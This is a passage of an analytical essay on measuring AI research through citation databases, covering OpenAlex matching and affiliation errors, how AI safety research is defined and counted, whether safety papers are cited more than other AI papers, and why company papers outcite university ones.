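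The Transformer paper shows how matching references can fail. Srivatsa (2025), in *Older works referencing newer works*, asked OpenAlex users why an article from 2020 appeared to cite a paper from 2025. Gabor Schubert of Stockholm University replied that the article had correctly cited the 2017 conference paper, which has no DOI. OpenAlex had apparently given that paper a DOI from a Chinese preprint server and the date it was uploaded there. Google Scholar listed about 70 versions of the paper. Schubert suggested automatically checking for works that were cited many times before their supposed publication date.

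This happened six weeks after OpenAlex launched a complete rewrite of its database. *Data Version 2 ("Walden") is now default for OpenAlex* (Priem, 2025) announced better reference parsing and 190 million new works. *Walden* (Haupka, 2026) confirmed that journal articles from 2018 to 2024 had more references than before. The rewrite seems to have improved the typical record, but it did not prevent a huge error in the record for one of the most influential papers in AI.

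A database also misses citations when it lacks the citing paper's reference list. Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *BIP! NDR (NoDoiRefs)*, extracted more than 510,000 citations from about 60,000 computer science conference and workshop papers without DOIs. Crossref and OpenCitations, two widely used sources of citation data, don't include citations from such papers. These gaps lower the citation count of any work that the papers cite, even if its own record is perfect.

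### Matching papers to companies

To compare companies, a database must also record where each author worked. Papers give this as free text, such as "MIT, Boston, USA". OpenAlex links the text to an institution using a machine-learning model, a set of correction rules and a separate matching tool. OpenAlex's *Institutions* reports that, on a standard test, this system finds about 92% of the institutions it should, and about 93% of its matches are correct.

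The test can't measure what happens when the text is missing. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) reports that about 51% of AI publications in OpenAlex have affiliation data. In *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, Jahn (2025) concluded that publishers probably don't send Crossref enough affiliation data, and that OpenAlex's rewrite also caused technical problems. In a message to other users, *Decrease in affiliation metadata* (2025), Jahn added that only about 6% of the articles Elsevier published in 2025 had affiliation data in the new version. OpenAlex has since fixed part of the problem by restoring institutions to about 20 million works, according to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026).

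Fattori (2026), in *Affiliation loss in 100+ authors works*, warns that OpenAlex queries can lose institutions when a paper has more than 100 authors, which biases comparisons between institutions. Some reports on large AI models have several hundred authors.

Cottier and colleagues found several such errors when they checked their company data in 2023. OpenAlex had consistently labelled the Chinese company SenseTime as "Group Sense", which was easy to correct. It had not linked OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the large language model that preceded ChatGPT, to OpenAI.

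OpenAlex had also credited OpenAI with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that helped start the current wave of AI research. The original paper listed no company, but a magazine reprinted it in 2017, when its co-author Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. OpenAlex treated the reprint as an OpenAI publication. It also swapped the employers of Sutskever and his co-author Geoffrey Hinton, listing Sutskever at Google and Hinton at OpenAI. The reprint had 18,199 citations, so Cottier and colleagues removed it.

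Adding 82 papers found by matching OpenAI's website to OpenAlex doubled the company's total to 163 papers. Its citations rose from about 13,000 to 20,000, but its citations per author per year fell from 163 to 96, because the average number of authors each year rose from 16 to 31. Leaving those papers out had understated OpenAI's total citations and overstated its researchers' productivity.

OpenAlex was missing company labels for both OpenAI and DeepMind papers. Searching the affiliation text for OpenAI's name found 236 works, compared with 81 that OpenAlex had linked to the company. The same search for DeepMind found 1,182 works, compared with 801. Cottier and colleagues repaired only OpenAI's records by hand, because a larger share of its works was unlinked and errors have a larger effect on the results for a company with so few papers. That was a sensible use of limited time, but it means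 the data for the two companies differ in quality.

### Why uneven errors matter more

Cottier and colleagues also compared citation counts for 42,255 papers that they could match by DOI between OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Semantic Scholar's counts were about 1.9 times as high on average, excluding papers with no citations in OpenAlex. The median was 1.4, so the average partly reflects some papers with very large gaps. The average also varied by company:

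| Company | Semantic Scholar's count divided by OpenAlex's | OpenAlex's count for a paper with 100 citations in Semantic Scholar, at that ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 4.2 | 24 |
| DeepMind | 3.6 | 28 |
| Google | 2.1 | 48 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 50 |
| Meta | 1.9 | 53 |
| IBM | 1.6 | 63 |

Missing citations distort comparisons between companies when a database misses a larger share for some companies than for others. At the ratios in the table, an OpenAI paper and an IBM paper with 100 citations each in Semantic Scholar would have 24 and 63 in OpenAlex, so IBM's paper would look more than twice as influential. If OpenAlex missed exactly half of every company's citations, the totals would be too low, but comparisons between companies would still be accurate.

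It isn't clear which database is more accurate. Semantic Scholar may find more real citations, but it may also make false matches or count the same citation from several sources. OpenAlex lost one of its main sources, Microsoft Academic Graph, in 2021, though Cottier and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap. They kept OpenAlex's counts because adjusting them by the ratios would only have increased the lead of companies already ahead. This reasoning holds for their ranking, but not for closer comparisons.

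The variation between companies may come from who cites them. Databases are worst at handling new preprints and conference papers without DOIs, and these papers probably cite OpenAI and DeepMind more often than they cite IBM. If so, OpenAlex would also undercount citations to AI safety papers more than citations to older kinds of AI research, because most safety papers are recent and so are the papers that cite them. The figures date from before OpenAlex's rewrite, so the current ratios may be quite different.

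### Anthropic's missing papers

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five AI companies and six American universities, and reported that OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic. OpenAlex had probably not linked any papers to the company, since the researchers also note that it includes most arXiv papers. They added research listed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites and papers that Delaney and colleagues had collected. Their data still had no citation count for the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's influential work on training with human feedback.

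Other datasets have the same weakness. The *Anthropic* page in a company tracker from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) lists only nine AI articles by the company between 2014 and 2024, with an average of 61 citations. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for papers among institutions and counted the equivalent of 62 Anthropic papers between January 2020 and March 2025, with an average of 131 citations.

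One cause may be the age of the model that OpenAlex uses to match institutions to the Research Organization Registry (ROR). OpenAlex last trained the model in April 2023 and says it can miss organisations that joined the registry later, so OpenAlex relies on correction rules and ROR's matching tool to catch them. ROR (2025) announced in January that OpenAlex had added a matching method that ROR had developed with Crossref, but this evidently did not solve the problem in time for Strauss and colleagues' dataset.

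OpenAlex's later rewrite and repairs may have linked Anthropic's papers to the company, so an analyst should compare OpenAlex's current list with Anthropic's own before using it. Universities can correct their records more easily than companies can, because OpenAlex offers its affiliation editor to academic and government members, while companies have to report errors one at a time. OpenAlex has also applied about 165,000 corrections from a tool run by the French research ministry.

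Filling the gaps by hand can create new inconsistencies. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website, which they acknowledge probably understates the influence of company research. They also say they used Google Scholar to fill in missing citation counts. If papers that already had a count in OpenAlex kept it, the results mix counts from two databases, and Google Scholar's higher counts favor the companies whose papers were missing from OpenAlex.

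### Research published outside the usual places

Some safety research never becomes a paper. Companies publish articles on their own websites, and when they release a model they often issue a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. Independent researchers write reports and blog posts, and many post on the Alignment Forum, a moderated website for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

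A bibliography of AI safety research compiled around the end of 2020 suggests that leaving out web items would exclude a lot of the field's work. For 2020 it lists 82 technical papers in formal formats, down from 92 in 2019, and 161 web items, up from 125. Web items make up about two thirds of the 2020 total, but their share of the research may differ. The compilers caution that a typical blog post is a smaller piece of research than a paper, and that they selected posts haphazardly. The formal total for 2020 is also probably too low, because new papers are hard to find until organisations list them or review articles cite them.

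Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv. The number of arXiv papers in their collection fell sharply after 2019 while the forum kept growing, so they suspected that they had missed recent papers. They trained a classifier to recognise alignment research and used it to add 4,621 more papers from arXiv's AI section. With these included, arXiv has more than twice as many items as the forum. But the classifier was only moderately accurate. Given one alignment paper and one other paper that alignment research cites, it ranked the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. Whether most alignment research is on the forum or on arXiv therefore depends heavily on which papers count as alignment research.

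Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical research, including work on the foundations of alignment and on human values, tends to appear on the Alignment Forum, while applied research, such as work on language models, tends to appear on arXiv. Citation databases therefore cover applied safety research much better than theory.

A hand-made bibliography can include forum posts, but it introduces other biases. The compilers of the 2020 list found papers mainly by asking safety organisations and searching review articles. One researcher pointed out that they had included a paper on robust image recognition with DeepMind co-authors but left out another by the same first author from the same year. The omitted paper had no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations. The compilers replied that both papers were borderline under their definition of safety research, which depended on a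 paper's motivation.

### Which way the omissions lean

Leaving out web research lowers the total number of safety publications and citations to them, but it can raise the average number of citations per publication. Suppose the 82 formal papers in the 2020 bibliography averaged 50 citations each and the 161 web items averaged 5. Including the web items would raise the total from 4,100 citations to 4,905 but lower the average from 50 to about 20. The average in a study of only formal papers may therefore be high partly because the study leaves out research that other papers rarely cite.

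Databases also miss some capability research, including extremely influential documents. OpenAI published its 2019 paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, on its website, and Cottier and colleagues list it in their references as a blog item. Leaving out a few documents like this lowers the average citation count for capability research. Strauss and colleagues exclude system cards, which removes information about both safety and capabilities. Companies may also keep capability research secret for commercial reasons, and databases can't count citations to unpublished papers.

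These omissions probably make safety research look better on average citations, since the missing safety items are mostly minor and the missing capability reports include some major ones. But the databases also miss citations from web articles and forum posts to formal papers. These probably go disproportionately to safety papers, so adding them would raise safety's average. A researcher could estimate the effect by collecting the references from a sample of web articles and forum posts, together with the technical reports that companies publish only on their websites. Until someone does, it is unclear whether the databases overstate or understate safety's average compared with capability research. They more clearly understate the volume of safety research, especially theoretical work.

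## How often safety papers are cited compared with other AI papers

The main evidence on whether AI safety papers get more citations than other AI papers comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). In 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gave an average of 33 citations for safety articles published from 2017 to 2022, about twice the average of 16 for all AI articles. In 2025, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gave averages of 28 and 16 for articles published from 2018 to 2023, a ratio of 1.75.

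The fall from 33 to 28 doesn't mean that safety research lost influence. ETO had dropped the articles from 2017, the ones with the most time to collect citations, and added those from 2023, when output jumped. The number of safety articles rose by half, from about 30,000 to 45,000, while their combined citations rose by only 27%, from about 990,000 to 1.26 million.

The newest data cover 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026). The tables give averages for countries and organisations rather than for safety research as a whole. ETO reports an average of 48.1 citations for safety articles with at least one author at an American organisation, 42% more than the 33.9 for all AI articles with such an author.

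All of these figures compare safety papers with AI research in general, which is much broader than capability work, so they don't show how safety papers compare with papers on new models and training methods. The general average includes research that applies AI in other fields. Nearly 200,000 of the articles from 2019 to 2024, about a tenth of the total, are about medicine. A hospital study that tests an existing image classifier on X-rays counts towards the average, although it makes no AI system more capable. The average also includes the safety articles themselves, but this matters less because they are only about 2% of the total, and removing them would lower the average from 16 to 15.8.

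### What ETO counts as safety research

AI safety has no agreed definition, and the main research archives have no category for it, so ETO wrote its own definition. ETO counts "research focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" with few harmful side effects in real-world use. This covers aligning systems with human intentions, monitoring and controlling them, explaining their decisions and removing unwanted bias. It also covers robustness, meaning that a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or designed to fool it. The definition usually leaves out general improvements in accuracy or efficiency and most research on privacy. ETO made it broad on purpose, and warns that readers mainly concerned about long-term risks may have a different body of research in mind.

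ETO then used a machine-learning model to apply the definition to the whole database. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of them, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 simple rules, most of which look for particular keywords, venues or dates. It used the rules to give rough labels to the 2,806 articles and 15,000 others, and trained the model on those labels. In a test against the staff's labels, the model found 80% of the safety research, and 73% of the articles it marked as safety research were marked correctly.

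These errors could raise or lower safety's average. If the mislabelled 27% are ordinary AI articles with 16 citations each, the real safety articles must average about 32 citations to produce an overall average of 28, so safety's true lead is larger than it appears. But if the model mostly mislabels popular papers on neighbouring topics, the true lead is smaller.

False matches may also make up a larger share of the articles the model labels as safety research in the full database than they did in the test, because real safety articles are rarer there. ETO's published scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were safety research, compared with only a few per cent of AI research as a whole.

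### How the definition moves the average

The compilers of the 2020 safety bibliography faced the same problem on a smaller scale. They wanted research motivated by the safety of "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Their decisions on two image-recognition papers were disputed. They included AugMix, a training method by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that helps image classifiers cope with blurred or noisy pictures, but left out a paper with four times as many citations, in which Hendrycks tested how well classifiers cope with such pictures. The omitted paper would have topped the list for 2019 by a wide margin.

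Only AugMix had co-authors from DeepMind, so the researcher who objected suspected that the compilers were judging motivation by the reputation of the authors' employer. The compilers replied that they were not experts and couldn't judge the importance of every potentially relevant paper. They added the missing paper but expected to remove it at the next review, because they thought someone would have written it even if nobody worried about transformative AI. The researcher answered that, by this standard, about half of the DeepMind papers should go too, since they covered almost the same topics. The compilers agreed to drop most of them.

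Both the broad and the narrow rule are defensible, but they can produce very different averages. The compilers warned that borderline papers have wider audiences and can dominate citation counts. If the 92 technical papers they listed for 2019 averaged 30 citations, adding one paper with 1,000 citations would raise the average to about 40.

Learning from human feedback is harder to classify because it belongs to both safety and capability work. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that runs ETO, lists reward learning as one of three main areas of safety research, along with robustness and interpretability. In reward learning, a model learns what its objective should be, which helps when designers can't specify exactly what they want. Learning from human feedback fits this description even when people use it to make a model better at writing code.

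Whether a paper counts as safety research under ETO's definition depends largely on what its authors emphasise. A paper showing that human feedback makes a chatbot follow its users' intentions would probably count. A paper that uses the same method to raise benchmark scores is less likely to, because ETO's guidelines weigh against articles that rely on benchmark gains to show their value.

Decisions about borderline papers affect the average citation count of safety papers far more than that of other papers, because there are far fewer safety papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the 2026 classification of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, counts "alignment training" as safety. This category has 457 of the 2,328 safety papers, or about a fifth. If they averaged 100 citations each and the other safety papers averaged 40, the safety average would be 52 with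 them and 40 without them. Moving them to the non-safety group would barely change that group's average, because it already has 53,466 papers.

### Why estimates of safety's share differ

The share of AI research that counts as safety also varies widely between studies. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, counted papers on large language models in Semantic Scholar. Their results look very different from ETO's:

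| Source | Safety research | Compared with | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETO | Broad definition, including bias and robustness | All AI articles in English, 2018–2023 | 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Frontier AI systems and misalignment | Papers at three conferences, 2025 | 6.1% |
| Silva and Oduro | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | Papers at ten conferences, 2025 | 6.4% |
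| Chu and colleagues | Safety of large language models | Papers on large language models, first two years after ChatGPT | About 20% |

Silva and Oduro define safety research more narrowly than ETO does, yet they find a share three times as large. One reason is that they cover only leading conferences, while ETO covers all AI research, including its many applications. Another is the period covered. Safety's share at the ten conferences was only 0.5% in 2020, but 3.1% over 2020 to 2025 as a whole. ETO's newest tables imply a share of about 3% for 2019 to 2024.

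The 20% figure may be too high. Chu and colleagues found that a search for papers on hallucination, in which a model invents false information, returned about 37,100 results, most of which mentioned the topic only as background. If their count of safety papers relied on a similar search, it would include many papers that are mainly about something else.

Silva and Oduro also object to the narrow definition of safety they measured. They argue that it treats catastrophic misuse as a safety problem but leaves racial discrimination to the separate field of ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 papers they classified as safety mention race. ETO's safety average includes research on unwanted bias, so it combines two fields that other studies keep separate.

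### Outliers

A few highly cited articles account for most of the citations to safety research. ETO calls an article top-cited if it is among the 10% of articles on its subject with the most citations in its publication year. The table shows how much these articles contribute to the American averages:

| Articles with an American author, 2019–2024 | Safety | All AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of articles | 11,829 | 261,681 |
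| Average citations | 48.1 | 33.9 |
| Number of top-cited articles | 1,643 | 43,026 |
| Average citations of top-cited articles | 235.3 | 152.6 |
| Top-cited articles as a share of all articles | 14% | 16% |
| Top-cited articles' share of citations | 68% | 74% |
| Average citations of the remaining articles | 17.9 | 10.5 |

Most American safety articles receive far fewer citations than the average of 48.1. The 86% outside the top-cited group average 17.9. But citations to AI research in general are at least as concentrated, so this concentration alone doesn't explain why safety has a higher average.

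Safety also leads by 70% among the remaining articles. Its overall lead is smaller, at 42%, because a larger share of American articles are top-cited in AI than in safety. The 70% figure slightly favors safety, since it leaves out 16% of the AI articles but only 14% of the safety articles. But removing another 302 safety articles to match, with 235 citations each, would still leave an average of about 11 citations. A small number of famous papers therefore can't explain all of safety's lead among American articles.

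### Country and subject

Country is a better explanation for part of the lead. American organisations contributed to 21% of safety articles but only 14% of AI articles, while Chinese organisations contributed to 12% and 25%. American articles also have more citations on average. The table compares safety with AI as a whole and with four subjects within it, for articles from 2019 to 2024:

| Average citations per article, by authors' country | Safety | All AI | Computer vision | Language processing | Adversarial machine learning | Large language models |
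| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 | 45.6 | 42.7 | 43.3 | 80.3 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 25.9 | 37.3 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 | 44.2 | 32.4 | 35.0 | 76.4 |
| Germany | 32.3 | 27.1 | 40.5 | 22.1 | 30.6 | 75.7 |
| Canada | 39.8 | 30.0 | 32.7 | 30.8 | 26.7 | 55.2 |
| India | 13.0 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 18.7 |
| Japan | 26.9 | 13.9 | 17.5 | 15.4 | 20.7 | 25.1 |

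Nine countries appear in ETO's tables for both safety and all AI: the seven above plus France and Italy. Safety articles average more citations in all nine, with leads ranging from 11% in the United Kingdom to 94% in Japan. Across all nine, safety articles average 38 citations and AI articles average 24, a lead of 59%. If safety articles had the same mix of countries as AI articles, they would average 34 citations and the lead would be 42%. The country mix therefore accounts for roughly 30% of the gap. This estimate is approximate because an article with authors in two countries counts in both.

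The same calculation may not hold for the earlier averages of 33 and 28. The American share of safety articles fell from 40% to 30% to 21% over ETO's three releases. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports improvements to the data on authors' organisations, so some of that fall may come from better records.

Subject also matters, at least for American research. The American safety average is 42% above the average for all AI, but only 5% above computer vision and 13% above natural language processing in ETO's data. It is 11% above the average in ETO's *Adversarial machine learning*, which covers a topic close to safety. Much of the American lead therefore comes from comparing safety with a very broad category. The average for all AI is lower than all four subject averages, which suggests that research outside these subjects lowers it.

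The pattern varies outside the United States. Chinese safety articles have 41% more citations than Chinese computer vision articles, so subject mix explains much less of safety's lead there. In the United Kingdom and Germany, computer vision articles have more citations than safety articles.

ETO gives much higher citation averages for large language models than for safety in most of these countries. In the United States, the averages are 80.3 and 48.1. Research on language models includes a lot of capability work, so this is closer to the comparison people usually want to make between safety and capability work. But the two categories overlap, since a paper on making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests belongs to both. ETO's safety category also includes many articles unrelated to language models. A fairer test would compare safety papers about language models with other papers about language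 models.

### Company authorship

Companies produce a larger share of safety research than of AI research as a whole, and company papers tend to be cited more. Among the companies and universities that Strauss and colleagues studied, companies produced 37% of the safety papers, compared with 29% of all papers on generative AI. In ETO's tables, six large American companies account for about 11% of American safety articles and 7% of American AI articles.

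Removing those six companies lowers the safety average from 48.1 to about 40.8 and the AI average from 33.9 to about 28.7. Safety's lead stays at 42% because both averages fall by about 15%. The calculation counts articles with authors from two of the six companies twice, and it leaves smaller companies in both averages. Even so, authorship by the largest companies doesn't appear to explain the American lead. Most of the companies in both tables have a lower average for safety than for their AI research as a whole.

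### Age and growth

Safety articles are newer on average than other AI articles, which should reduce their citation counts. Between 2019 and 2024, American output of safety articles rose by 66%, compared with 35% for all AI articles. Chinese output rose by 365% for safety and 119% for all AI. If output grew at a steady rate over that period, the average safety article appeared about five months later than the average AI article in China, and about six weeks later in the United States. ETO does not adjust its averages for age, and doing so would probably increase safety's lead slightly.

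However, growth also raises citations to early safety articles. Judging by the conference counts, it could give them a severalfold lead if safety papers mostly cited one another. ETO's averages are consistent with this. Research on large language models, which grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024, has the highest averages of the subjects in the table for every country except Japan.

But a country's articles on a subject can average many citations even if its output on that subject isn't growing quickly. American output on adversarial machine learning fell by 9% over the same period, yet the articles average 43.3 citations. Growth could still explain this, since Chinese output on the topic doubled and Chinese authors can cite American articles. To find out how much growth has increased citations of safety research, one would need to know which papers cite it.

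Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured co-authorship rather than citations, so their study does not show how often safety papers are cited. They analysed 6,442 papers on safety and ethics from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed within one of the two fields. Two groups that rarely write papers together may still cite each other often. Roytburg and Miller avoided citation networks partly because they considered citations a noisy sign of how researchers receive each other's ideas.

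The 83.1% also seems to leave out many of the authors who connect the two fields. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to sort authors into safety, ethics and a mixed group, which contained 51% of the authors in their network. They found that 73.5% of safety authors' links were with other safety authors and 68.2% of ethics authors' links were with other ethics authors. These percentages match the overall 83.1% exactly if we leave out all links to mixed authors. The figure therefore measures how rarely specialists from the two fields work together, but it doesn't measure how often either field cites the other or how often capability papers cite safety work.

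### Benchmarks and reach into other fields

Another possible explanation is that safety research produces many benchmarks, which later papers cite whenever they use them. Chu and colleagues tested part of this idea by comparing 31 papers that introduced safety benchmarks with 382 other safety papers, all from the two years after ChatGPT's release. The papers covered hallucination, getting around a model's safety training, and hiding instructions in the text that a model reads. They removed self-citations and counted citations both in total and per day.

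There was no significant difference on either measure. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen benchmark paper would have more total citations than a randomly chosen other paper about 57% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 66%, so a moderate advantage for benchmark papers remains possible. The other papers usually had higher averages, even though benchmark papers had slightly more citations in pairwise comparisons. This can happen when a few papers have extremely high counts.

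Benchmark papers and other safety papers also didn't differ significantly in how many scientific fields cited them. But Chu and colleagues included only safety papers, so their study can't show whether safety research reaches more fields than capability research. They took the other safety papers from four curated reading lists, which also included all the benchmark papers. Such lists tend to feature well-known work, so the results may not hold for lesser-known papers.

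The authors' reputations were more closely related to citations than the type of paper was. Among the benchmark papers, the highest h-index of any author had a correlation of 0.73 with total citations. Benchmarks whose code ran also had more citations per day than those with no available code, but code quality wasn't significantly related to citations. Famous authors may write more useful papers, or their names may attract attention, and these correlations can't separate the two. If safety research has more famous authors than other AI research, that could explain part of its lead in citations, but ETO's tables don't include authors' reputations.

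### Whether safety papers have more influence

Safety papers may also have more citations because they influence more later research. The other explanations, including growth, don't rule this out, but the citation averages can't confirm it because they don't show why anyone cited the papers.

The averages give only limited support to the claim that safety research is unusually influential, because American safety articles have only slightly more citations than American articles on computer vision or language processing, and far fewer than those on large language models. Supporting the claim for the United States would require other evidence, such as how often later researchers adopt the methods of safety research. The Chinese figures weaken the claim less, but no one has yet adjusted them for authors' reputations or for growth in the number of citing papers.

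### A comparison that could separate the explanations

No published study appears to have made a matched comparison, pairing each safety paper with capability papers that are similar in other respects. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* makes its classifications public and suggests analysing citation networks as future work. Its data separate general capabilities from ethics and reliability, which ETO's general average does not.

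An analyst could start with papers from the same conference and year and match them by subject, so that a safety paper about language models is compared only with capability papers about language models. Further matching could take account of the month when each paper first appeared, the authors' countries, whether any of them worked for a company, and their earlier citation records. The analyst would then count every paper's citations over the same period, such as its first two years. For n safety papers, the average difference would be

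D = (1/n) Σ (ln(1 + sᵢ) − mᵢ)

where sᵢ is the number of citations to a safety paper and mᵢ is the average of ln(1 + C) for its matches, C being each match's citation count. If D is 0.3, safety papers typically have about 35% more citations than similar capability papers, since e^0.3 is 1.35.

Adding the matching criteria one at a time would show how much each contributes. For example, if safety papers had 50% more citations when matched only by conference and year, but 10% more after also matching by subject, most of the lead would come from the subjects that safety researchers choose. The order would matter somewhat because the criteria overlap. Papers about language models are more likely to have company authors, so matching by subject also removes part of any effect of company authorship.

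The number of safety papers limits how small a difference the study could detect. Suppose the logarithms of citation counts vary as much among similar papers as Radicchi and colleagues found within a field and year, and each safety paper has ten matches. With only the 48 safety papers from 2022, a lead of up to about 40% could be due to chance. With all 519 from 2022 to 2024, the margin would be about 11%, which should be small enough to detect a lead as large as the one in ETO's American averages.

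Even close matching would not remove the effect of growth in safety research on citation counts. To measure that effect, an analyst would have to sort the citing papers into safety and other research, then compare how often each group cites the matched papers. A safety paper with many citations from capability papers has reached beyond its own field. If nearly all of its citations come from other safety papers, it may still be influential, but growth could account for more of its lead.

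The analyst should also repeat the comparison, counting papers on human feedback first as safety work and then as capability work. If safety's lead disappeared in the second count, it would depend on how one classifies a single line of research. ETO's *Documentation* for its OpenAlex overlay describes safety labels that researchers can use with OpenAlex. These labels would allow a similar test beyond the three conferences, under ETO's broader definition.

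Matching papers by their authors' earlier citations helps to show whether the same researchers would get more citations by working on safety. But if safety research attracts unusually good researchers, matching removes the part of its influence that comes from their ability. A funder choosing a topic for an existing team would want the matched result, while a historian asking how much safety papers have shaped AI research would also want the unmatched comparison.

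## Why company papers are cited more than university papers

AI papers with company funding get more citations than other AI papers. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used acknowledgements to sort 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences by funding source. They report that 12% of industry-funded papers published between 2018 and 2022 had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none.

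These percentages exaggerate the gap because papers in larger groups need more citations to count as high-impact. Each percentage is a group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The 4,801 industry-funded papers have an h-index of 570, meaning that 570 of them, or 12%, have at least 570 citations each. The much larger group with other funding has an h-index of 893, so a paper in that group needed at least 893 citations to count. The last column of the table estimates the percentages for groups of equal size, assuming that each group's citations follow a lognormal curve with the reported mean and median.

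| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index as a share of papers | Same share for 4,801 papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 12% | 12% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 4% | 9% |
| None recorded | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 2% | 4% |

The medians are a better guide. A typical industry-funded paper has about twice as many citations as a typical paper with other funding. But Gnewuch and Ruas did not adjust these figures for the papers' age, topic or authors. They also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The correct share is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

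Funding is also different from authorship. A university paper that lists a Google grant counts as industry-funded, while a paper by Google staff may count as unfunded if it lists no funder.

### Whether these papers mainly cite one another

Gnewuch and Ruas describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, but by their own measure it is less insular than research with other funding or no funding. They take the share of a group's references that go to its own papers and subtract the average share that all three groups give to those papers. For industry-funded papers, the difference is 2 percentage points, or 3 points when compared with only the other two groups.

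Industry-funded papers' weak preference for citing one another can't explain their citation lead. They are about a tenth of the sample but, judging by the group averages, receive about 22% of its citations. If they make about a tenth of the references, an extra 3% of those going to one another would shift only 0.3% of all references.

The results are different when researchers group papers by where the authors work. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, found that industry teams favour one another's papers more than academic teams do. Company researchers may therefore cite one another more than company-funded researchers as a whole do, but they write too few papers for this to explain most of the citation lead.

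Industry-funded papers also cite slightly newer work, which is 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for papers with other funding and just over 5 years for unfunded papers. The gap between the two funded groups is only about seven weeks. Citing newer work may be a sign that the authors work on newer topics, but it doesn't in itself bring a paper more citations.

### How large the lead is

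Most earlier studies compared papers by their authors' employers. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) examined 10,772 papers published between 2015 and 2019 at NeurIPS, ICML and the computer vision conference CVPR. Industry papers had a higher median citation count than academic papers in every year. The gap was widest for papers from 2015, which had had the most time to gather citations. The study's list of company names included DeepMind but not OpenAI.

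Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, started with about 230,000 documents. Those written jointly by companies and universities averaged over 50% more citations than pure company documents and three times as many as pure university ones. But this sample covered all years, and over a third of the company documents were patents or other items from outside journals and conferences. Such items tend to get fewer citations. Among only the journal and conference papers from 2012 onwards, pure company papers averaged the most citations at 83.6, compared with 70 for joint papers and about 17 for university papers.

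A few famous papers account for much of that fivefold lead. BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, had more than 15,000 citations. The sample has about 1,500 pure company papers, so BERT alone adds about 10 citations to their average. The company average falls to 41.3 without Google's papers, and to 24.3 without papers from the three companies that published most. At five major AI conferences, company papers averaged 80 citations and university papers 24, but both groups had a median of 5.

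The lead also seems to be recent and specific to AI. Färber and Tampakis found almost no difference among papers from 2012, but company papers from 2015 averaged about 300 citations, compared with 21 for university papers. They found no significant difference in electrical engineering. They also describe a study by Philipp Hartmann and Joachim Henkel that found no clear citation advantage for companies at five AI conferences between 2004 and 2016. Any explanation therefore has to involve something that changed in AI after about 2012, when deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) took off.

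*Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) reports an average of 23 citations for industry papers, 11 for joint papers and 10 for academic papers. Yet universities produced 67 of the 100 most-cited papers, close to their 73% share of all the papers.

Liang and colleagues made the most careful comparison. Among conference papers from 2015, those by industry-only teams were 73.78% more likely than those by academic-only teams to be in the most-cited 10% five years later. Liang and colleagues then modelled the logarithm of citations after three years for 149,303 papers, adding one set of adjustments at a time. Converting their results back from natural logarithms gives these leads over academic-only teams:

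| Adjusted for | Industry-only teams | Joint teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 30% | 63% |
| Team size | 22% | 51% |
| Team size, authors' seniority and h-index | 21% | 41% |
| All of these and subfield | 20% | 39% |

The full model also controls for publication year. A typical company paper therefore has a 20% lead over a similar university paper, much smaller than the fivefold gap in averages. The causes of this lead may differ from what produces very highly cited papers such as BERT.

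### Computing power and hiring

Large companies own far more of the specialised processors (GPUs) used to train AI models. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, tested whether papers that used more GPU power were cited more, using 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. Papers with industry authors reported more powerful hardware. But after adjustments, ten times as much GPU power was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank among papers on the same topic from the same year. Adding GPU power to the statistical model explained another 0.4% of the variation in rank.

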